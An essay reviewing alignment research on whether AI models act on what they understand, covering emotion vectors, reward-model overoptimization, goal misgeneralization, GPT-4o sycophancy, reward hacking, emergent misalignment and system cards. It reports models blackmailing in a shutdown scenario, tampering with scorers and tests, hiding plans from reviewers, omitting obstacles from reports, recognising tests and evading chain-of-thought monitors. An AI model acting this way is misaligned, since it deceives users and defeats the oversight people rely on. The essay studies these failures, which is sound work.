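A test of similarity can't tell us whether either network has a concept of happiness. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts of emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, where they work. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion, then recorded the network's internal activity as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged the activity over its stories, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed patterns that also appear in neutral text. The result is a direction in the network's activity, which they call an emotion vector.

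To check whether the vectors responded to more than the names of emotions, the researchers tried messages that imply an emotion without naming it. The "happy" vector responded to a parent's news that a daughter had taken her first steps, and the "desperate" vector to a message from someone who was out of work and facing eviction.

In another test, a user writes that he feels great because he has taken some Tylenol and all his pain is gone, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, activity along the "terrified" vector rose in the later layers. The network's response depended on what the dose meant for the user, even though he said he felt great. The vector seems to reflect the danger of the situation, which is different from classifying him as unhappy. Still, Hibbard's original recogniser would have had only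 the man's cheerful expression as evidence.

The researchers also tried to detect emotions that characters hide. They trained a simple classifier on the network's activity during dialogues in which speakers showed, hid or had no occasion to express one of 15 emotions. It identified hidden emotions 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that triggered it most strongly had little emotional content. It had probably learned quirks of the invented dialogues, much as the network in the tank story learned the weather. Claude may still represent hidden feelings in some other way, since the researchers found a separate pattern for characters who stay outwardly calm when they might be expected to show anger.

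These results mostly favour Legg. A system far weaker than a superintelligence has a concept of happiness that covers many situations and doesn't depend on a particular word or a smile. But the vectors come from the model's own stories, so they capture what it writes when someone asks for a happy character. They also represent an emotion at one moment. The tests don't show whether Claude would count the people who drink the drugged water as truly happy, or how it would weigh a bad week against a good decade.

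### Strengthening and weakening the vectors

A concept that researchers can detect inside a network might have no effect on what the network does. To test this, Sofroniew and colleagues added emotion vectors to a model's activations or subtracted them. They first had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities and ranked the activities by its choices. "Be trusted with something important to someone" ranked far above helping to defraud elderly people. Strengthening the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. An activity that had an even chance of being chosen over another would then be chosen about 77% of the time. Strengthening the "hostile" vector lowered the rating by an average of 303 points, which would reduce an even chance to about 15%.

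The vectors also affected more serious behaviour. In one test, the model plays a company's AI assistant that is about to be replaced, and it discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22% of trials. Slightly strengthening the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, and slightly strengthening the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effect did not depend simply on whether the emotion was pleasant.

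Strengthening the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vectors made the model more likely to agree with false beliefs. One user claimed his paintings predicted the future and was afraid to paint disasters. The unaltered model politely explained how coincidence and memory could produce this impression. With the "loving" vector strengthened, the model told him his art was a profound gift. The vector seems to represent the warmth of love better than the concern for someone's interests that Hibbard wanted from his machines.

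None of this shows that Claude feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues write that the vectors do not imply any subjective experience and may work quite differently from human emotions. The same vectors respond to the emotions of the user, the assistant and characters in a story. They represent whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the researchers found no activity that tracks one character's mood throughout a conversation. Luo Lab, a laboratory at Stanford, comments in *how emotions affect llms* that it is debatable whether such work can teach us about emotion in biological brains.

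A machine doesn't have to be capable of happiness to understand it, just as a doctor who has never had a migraine can learn to recognise one.

### Agreement with people

Sofroniew and colleagues made one direct comparison between their vectors and human ratings. The vectors differ mainly along a line from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and next along a line that separates serene states from angry or playful ones. An earlier study had measured how pleasant and how intense people consider various emotions, and 45 of these were also on the researchers' list. The first line had a correlation of 0.81 with pleasantness, and the second had a correlation of 0.66 with intensity. The first therefore accounts for about two thirds of the variation in pleasantness, and the second for somewhat less than half of the variation in intensity.

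The researchers did not find this very surprising, because simple statistics about how people use words might reveal a similar structure. They also cite work by Wu and colleagues in which emotion features inside language models predicted people's ratings of words across languages, which is some evidence that the models' concepts are not specific to English. But matching people's ratings of words is easier than matching their judgements about lives. People in two countries may agree that contentment is pleasant and calm, and still disagree about whether a woman was better off for giving up her career to look after her parents.

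In surveys of such judgements, agreement on easy cases can hide disagreement about hard ones. Suppose a survey has 100 questions about who is living well. On 90 of them, 95% of people in both countries give the same answer. On the other ten, 80% of people in the first country say yes and 80% in the second say no. A model that always gives the first country's majority answer will agree with people there 93.5% of the time, and with people in the second country 87.5% of the time. It contradicts most people in the second country on all ten contested questions, even though both rates are high and only six percentage points apart. For the same reason, we couldn't infer from a high rate of agreement which of the rival theories of well-being a model had learned, or whether it had learned one at all.

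### Inputs that someone chose to mislead

The inputs discussed so far have mostly been ordinary pictures, stories and messages. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network misclassify them. Researchers have found them in all kinds of neural networks.

A very simple recogniser shows how this can happen. Suppose it takes a black-and-white photograph with 65,536 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and classifies the face as happy if the total is above zero. A frowning face gets a total of −3. Someone then changes every pixel by 0.01, making it brighter where the weight is positive and darker where it is negative. Each change adds only 0.0001 to the total, but together they add about 6.6, which raises it to about 3.6. The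 recogniser now classifies the frowning face as happy, although the photograph looks the same to a person.

Random changes of the same size would mostly have cancelled out, typically moving the total by only about 0.03. A recogniser like this could therefore do well on thousands of blurred or grainy photographs and still fail on one designed to fool it. The surveillance systems that Hibbard cited in 2006 are evidence only of how well recognisers work on pictures that nobody has altered to fool them. A machine that gets its reward from the recogniser has a reason to find pictures that have been altered in this way, even if it knows that an altered frown is still a frown.

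### Searching for the highest score

Companies that train chatbots face a version of this problem. They can't ask people to judge every answer, so they train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model plays the same role as Hibbard's recogniser.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this training goes too far. Human judgements are expensive, so they treated the scores of one large reward model as the truth instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then searched for answers that a smaller model scored highly and checked how the large model scored them.

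They used two kinds of search. In best-of-n selection, the chatbot writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot so that it writes high-scoring answers more often. They measured how far each method had gone with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the final answers have the same probabilities as the original ones and grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm.

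If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true quality R follows these formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how much the search helps at first, and β describes how much the reward model's errors reduce quality later. Both depend on the reward model and the method. The score that the search optimizes is harder to predict, but it keeps rising.

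For example, let α be 1 and β be 0.25 in the best-of-n formula. These values are made up, but they give a curve of the kind that Gao and colleagues found. For the proxy, which is the smaller model's score, the same formula with a β of 0.05 gives a rough idea:

| Answers to choose from | d | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
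| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.14 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 3.20 | 0.00 |

True quality is highest when the program picks from about 150 answers. The proxy score is still rising there, so someone who watched only that score would see no reason to stop. With 24 million answers, the chosen answer is no better than one picked at random, although its proxy score is the highest in the table. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and the formula correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

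With reinforcement learning, true quality also rises and then falls, but at a different distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, true quality peaks when d is about 2.7 and returns to its starting value when d is about 7.4.

Gao and colleagues think this decline comes mainly from answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training examples, for instance, the reward model may keep preferring longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping. Random error alone would not produce the decline. If the proxy is the true quality plus independent noise that varies just as much, an answer with a proxy score of 4 will have a true quality of about 2 on average, and one with a score of 6 will have about 3. The proxy exaggerates the differences, but answers with higher scores are still better on average.

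This is close to what Yudkowsky predicted for the smile recogniser. The reward models classify ordinary answers well, and their mistakes matter most for the unusual answers that a strong search finds. But the models had at most 3 billion parameters and were much less capable than current systems, so the experiment doesn't show what a superintelligence would get wrong.

### Do larger reward models close the gap?

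Gao and colleagues tested reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters and found that β fell smoothly as the models grew. In the example, halving β to 0.125 doubles the best achievable quality from 1 to 2 and moves the peak from about 150 answers to about 24 million. More training data generally helped, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons made almost no difference. Legg can take some encouragement from this, because more capable reward models had concepts that held up better under search. But a smaller β moves the peak further away without removing it, and a more powerful machine can search further.

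A larger chatbot exploited the same reward model no more than a smaller one did. The researchers compared only two sizes, and neither was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. They warned that their formulas might not hold for systems that could.

The problem also occurs in newer methods that drop the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality. Less capable models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

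It is less clear how far today's largest reward models have narrowed the gap. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the experiment by Gao and colleagues as the closest earlier measurement. It notes that they did not find an explicit law for the effect of more preference data, and describes accurate laws of this kind as an eventual goal. Applying the old curves to current systems would mean extrapolating far beyond the measured range.

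Fresh judgements from people may help more than size. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of pausing reinforcement learning several times to collect new comparisons and train a new reward model. Dividing the same total distance d into k equal rounds makes the final true quality βd log k higher than a single round would. With an α of 1 and a β of 0.5, a single round to a distance of 7.4 leaves quality where it started, but four shorter rounds raise it by about 5. This supports Hibbard's decision in 2004 to let the recogniser keep learning. The calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first, and Gao and colleagues expected it to fail if the rounds became too short. The method also depends on people who can still judge what the system produces and are free to say what they think.

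The experiment treated the large reward model as the truth, so it left out the possibility that people's judgements are wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball, and the people judging it approved because they thought it was. A larger reward model trained on their approval would only have become better at predicting when a hand looks as if it is holding something.

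## Evidence on whether trained models act on what they understand

The robotic hand learned to look successful, but it probably had no concept of what people mean by grasping. Large language models can usually explain what their users want, so researchers can test whether the models act on that understanding.

When a model doesn't act on what it understands about people's wishes, there are three possible explanations. It may have the wrong goal, such as a high score on a test when the user wanted a program that works. It may have a weak goal that another aim outweighs, like a cook who wants the people she feeds to be happy but is afraid of losing her job. Or, through a lapse of competence, it may not notice that its actions conflict with what people want. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, used to list misaligned goals and execution errors as separate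 sources of risk. A newer version groups both under failures that originate with the model. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi wanted to keep them separate.

The explanations lead us to expect different things:

| Explanation | If someone asks about its conduct | If it has an honest way out | As models improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | It knows that people would object | It takes it only if this serves the goal | It fails more skilfully |
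| Weak goal | It knows that people would object | It usually takes it | The result depends on which aim grows stronger |
| Lapse of competence | It often sees no conflict | It often misses it | It fails less often |

A failure can have more than one cause, and few experiments check all of these predictions.

### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers first distinguished a wrong goal from a lack of ability in much simpler systems. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play the game, rewarding it only for reaching the coin. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the network still avoided the obstacles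 skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" uses the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than what its reward measured. Its formal definition compares the probability that an agent pursuing some reward would produce a given run of the game, p_agt(τ), with the probability that a mechanism pursuing nothing would produce it, p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the system earns little of the intended reward and p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ) on average. A character that keeps walking into the first wall also earns little reward, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

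A later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), shows how easily the problem can be mistaken for partial success. Its standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 56%, because the coin is often on the way. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

The remedy in this case was simple. Langosco and colleagues found that the network did far better if just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the network to find them anywhere. Both changes gave the network levels in which running to the end did not guarantee getting the coin.

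Langosco and colleagues also tested a case with no obvious right answer. They trained a network to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, so the choice came from the network's inductive bias.

CoinRun is weak evidence about understanding, since the network may never have had a concept of a coin separate from the end of the level. But the reward measured exactly what the researchers wanted, and the network still learned a different goal. Under Hibbard's plan, even a perfect recogniser of happiness might therefore leave a machine with a different goal if, during training, happiness always came with something easier to pursue.

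### Rewarding approval

The nearest real case to Hibbard's plan happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

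OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, including rewards for correct, helpful and safe answers. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Among other changes, it also altered how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping the flattery in check. OpenAI added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, posted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

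A made-up example shows how a small change of weights can have this effect. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.6, while the users' buttons give the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If the buttons make up 40% of the total reward, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.76 to 0.72. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.70. The model's knowledge of what would be good for the user can stay the same.

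Approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. Wentworth had worried about this kind of trial and error.

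Lost competence probably doesn't explain the behavior, since the previous version gave more balanced answers and a single update is unlikely to have removed that ability. A weak goal fits OpenAI's account better, because the account describes one reward losing influence to others. But the account is about the rewards, so it doesn't show whether the model had come to want approval or had just picked up a habit of agreeing.

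Hibbard could object that this was not his design. He wanted machines to give heavy weight to long-term happiness, whereas people press a thumbs-up button seconds after reading an answer. The objection is fair, but a company can quickly collect ratings from millions of people and would have to wait years to measure their long-term happiness. The episode went better than Yudkowsky's stories do. People noticed the problem within days, fully restoring the old version took about 24 hours, and the model had no means of stopping them.

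### Cheating on programming tasks

Reward hacking provides a more direct test, because researchers can ask the model what it thought it was doing. In June 2025 METR, which tests AI systems' abilities, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. It had given models difficult programming and research tasks that were scored automatically, and some models manipulated the scoring instead. In one example, which *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) mentions, a model tampered with the function that tells a program the time, to fool the scorer. When METR asked OpenAI's o3 whether conduct like this matched what the user intended, o3 answered that it did not.

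METR also tried adding requests to the instructions. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results:

| Added to the instructions | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

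These rates are all multiples of 5%, so METR may have run each version 20 times. If so, the differences amount to only two or three attempts and could easily be chance. But no request came close to stopping the cheating. A smaller test of five models, *quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in llms*, likewise found that o3 cheated most, often after being told not to.

The model's answer to METR doesn't by itself rule out a lapse, because people often recognise afterwards a mistake they missed at the time. Better evidence comes from the chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they act. Rogero, who reviewed the subject for MIRI, quotes OpenAI models in training that plan to skip the real work because the tests check only the final result. One passage ends "Let's hack." A model that writes this has noticed the difference between passing the tests and doing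 the task. Other cases are less clear. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of the episodes included an explicit rationale, and Thaman thought models often present an exploit to themselves as legitimate problem-solving.

In many tests it is hard to prove that a model cheated. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by designing tasks that a model could pass only by breaking its instructions. They took programming problems from two established collections and changed the tests to contradict the written description. For example, a model might have to write a program that recognises prime numbers, with a test that requires it to reject 7. The instructions said that the description took priority over the tests, and that a model that found a faulty test should stop and report it. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote a program that behaves correctly except on the exact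 input in the faulty test.

OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of problems from large software projects when one test had a wrong expected value, and on 54% when two tests contradicted each other. Part of the difference may be honest confusion, since a model could take a single odd test as a better guide to what the user wants than the description, but it couldn't read two contradictory tests that way. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time.

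Instructions made much more difference here than in METR's tests. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest, while o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. On the large projects, the strict instructions reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

Zhong and colleagues then let the models stop without failing repeatedly, by submitting a phrase that asked for human help and ended the task at once. On the large projects, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. This suggests a weak goal more than a lapse, because a model that hadn't noticed the contradiction would have had no reason to ask for help. But a model whose only goal is to finish might also ask for help, so the result doesn't exclude a wrong goal. The option reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated about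 half the time without it.

Rogero reports that OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research tested directly for a wrong goal. They trained o3 on claims about what users and developers prefer and what the grading program prefers, then tested it in cases where the two conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader's preferences, and did so more as its training progressed. We would expect this if training on scores teaches a model to want scores. But the experiment covered only one model, in conflicts the researchers arranged, so it doesn't show how much of the cheating elsewhere has the same cause.

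Newer models still cheat. According to Rogero, METR found in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode test. In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's software tasks than any other public model. The same month, the software company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at another benchmark, and the model classified 63% of the successful solutions as coming from finding a known answer. Finding answers this way defeats the purpose of a test, although a user who just wants working code might not mind. The most serious case came in July, when OpenAI's models attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on a test.

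The research organisation Transluce examined records of people using AI systems to write code in real use. It looked for models that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and classed nearly 2% of the records as severe cases. That rate is low, but someone who runs a hundred sessions should expect about two such cases.

If lapses of competence caused most of the cheating, cheating should become rarer as models improve. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, except that newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Rogero also cites SpecBench, a benchmark of long programming tasks on which more capable models cheated less. Thaman's results may explain some of the disagreement. Models that behaved well on his standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions, so a better model may cheat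 less on an old test only because it can now pass without cheating.

### Emergent misalignment

A model that learns to cheat might also behave badly in other situations, since a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues suggests that narrow habits can spread. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment.

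*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause it. The effect seems to have depended on what the flaws implied about whoever was giving the answers, since a teacher may have a good reason to write insecure code, while an assistant who slips it to a customer does not.

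Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. After training on bad car advice, it answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurdly wrong advice. The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning, where the model has no example to copy. Wang and colleagues concluded that broad misbehaviour is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it.

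They then looked inside GPT-4o for patterns of activity that had grown stronger in training. The one they called the "toxic persona" affected the behaviour most. Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the altered models behave better. Some reasoning models wrote in their chains of thought that they were playing a "bad boy". Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four other models. Strengthening a single pattern produced malicious answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for the text that best matched these patterns and found stories about villains and domination. This supports Anthropic's account of training as the selection of a character.

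Wang and colleagues took a model that had become malicious after training on insecure code and removed the misalignment by training it on 200 harmless examples, a thirtieth of the number in Betley's dataset.

In emergent misalignment, a model that starts recommending bank robbery after training on bad advice about brakes must have some general representation of bad conduct that connects the two, as Legg and Wentworth would expect. If it had learned only thousands of separate rules about good behaviour, the advice about brakes would not have had this effect. But the same representation can push the model towards good or bad behaviour, and knowing what is good did not stop a model from doing the opposite after a modest amount of training. Bensinger's genie could be such a model, though an accident in training would have produced it rather than a line of code.

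The connection may be weaker than this suggests. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how similarly a model represents a new question and a set of harmful training examples before it is trained on them. The more similar the representations were, the worse the model's answer was after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the result from the best-performing layer of each network, so the correlation for single questions is probably weaker. Still, the result suggests that harmful training worsens answers less as questions become less similar to the training examples.

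Rewriting the same content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, roughly halved the misalignment on average. Li and colleagues also compared the internal directions that separate good from bad answers in models trained on different harmful datasets. The directions from medical and financial advice were very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made that model worse.

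Li and colleagues therefore reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. When they asked an unaltered model to play such a character, it was evil whether or not the question resembled the training examples. Their results seem to rule out a single switch, but they are consistent with a model that has several overlapping ideas of bad conduct. If so, training that corrects one of these ideas may leave the others unchanged.

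Models that learn to reward hack can similarly start to misbehave in other ways. Wang and colleagues found that training a model on real programming tasks in which it cheated made it more likely to deceive people and undermine oversight, though not malicious in general. According to Rogero, Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback stopped this behavior in casual conversation but not in complex tasks.

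Anthropic had more success with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but it no longer learns that it is the kind of system that disobeys. This resembles the educational code in Betley's comparison, because in both cases the behavior stays the same but the context changes its meaning. Rogero notes that nobody understands well why inoculation prompting works and that it has known gaps.

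### Shaping values with text

If models get their ideas of how an AI behaves from text, their makers could change the text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus millions of invented articles, stories and lectures about AI systems in difficult situations, which made up about 1% of the text. The AI behaved well in one model's set of documents and badly in the other's.

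The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it questions with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make the new system loyal either to the developers' aims or to the model's own. Some questions matched the situations in the invented documents, and others came from textbooks that the researchers had not used to write those documents.

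| Training text | Bad choices, matched questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% is the more impressive result, because the model had not been trained on any documents about those particular questions. Much of the benefit also survived the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When asked to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of the initial training gave most of the benefit, and the drop in general ability was at most four percentage points.

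Surprisingly, after the later training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI chose badly less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may remove bad behaviour more easily when the model has a clear idea of it.

These were small models, and the multiple-choice questions they answered measure what a model predicts an AI assistant would do. METR's tests show that a model can disapprove of cheating in conversation and still cheat when it is trying to raise its score on a hard task. Nobody has yet shown that models with higher scores on these questions behave better in that situation.

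Other researchers are trying more ambitious versions. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds first-person reflections on values to about 10% of the documents, so that the model learns the assistant's character along with everything else. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) tries to teach compassion for animals through documents and compares this with ordinary training on conversations. The comparison is uneven, because the model trained on documents saw about 27 times as much relevant text. Compassion is still a useful value to test, because it is closer to what Hibbard wanted than a refusal to deceive is.

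### Repairing known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) offers some of the best evidence that modest training can bring a model's behaviour into line with what it knows. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours trying to reduce each of ten common faults, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on a small open model, checked the scores and tried again.

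A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If a model's answers were truthful 60% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, the method achieved a quarter of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve on just one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities.

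For each fault, the best method also improved results on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly all of them appeared in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The automated researchers did better than 28 human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

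The rules forbade training the small model to copy a more capable one, and 74% of the methods trained it on text it had written itself. Nearly all the methods for reducing sycophancy had the model write answers that did not give in to the user, then trained it on those answers. Since the model could already write such answers, its sycophancy was not mainly due to a lack of ability, and training had to make it use the ability it had.

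In separate runs on sycophancy, however, the complete system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which seems to encourage cheating. Their approach also needs a benchmark for every fault, so it can't correct faults that nobody has thought to measure.

Another experiment, closer to commercial practice, used an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the unfinished model's alignment score to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The comparison probably overstates how well Sonnet did, because Sonnet was working to raise this particular score. The unfinished version had also already had some training in good behaviour.

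Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at or with Anthropic, found that the automated researchers also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the system resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In eight cases it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed it, which it could hardly have done without understanding the rule.

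### What the latest system cards report

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. Developers have a commercial interest in these results, but the cards cover the most capable systems and sometimes include unfavorable findings.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported in October that GPT-6.1 Terra, a smaller model OpenAI has since released, was more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope and to be honest about its limitations and the obstacles it had met. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after briefly pausing training of its most capable systems. It resumed training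 only after cutting off their internet access.

The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is less encouraging than the news about Terra. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Any of the three causes could explain such an omission. The model might want its work to look finished, value brevity over honesty, or fail to realise that the obstacle mattered. The first would be the most worrying, because a user who relies on the report can't easily detect it.

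GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, which makes good results harder to interpret. A model might recognise 80% of its tests and always behave well in those, but misbehave in 10% of the situations it takes to be real. Its makers would then measure a misbehaviour rate of 2%, while its users would experience 10%. Thezvi thinks similar scores mean that developers are falling behind, because tests tend to become more misleading and the challenges harder. That is plausible, but a model might also recognise a test and behave no differently.

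In some tests, the new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading programs that monitor its chain of thought. Much of the evidence that models know when they are cheating comes from reading that reasoning, and Legg's proposal also depends on being able to read it. If models learn to leave such evidence out of their chain of thought, developers will find it harder to tell a wrong goal from a mistake.
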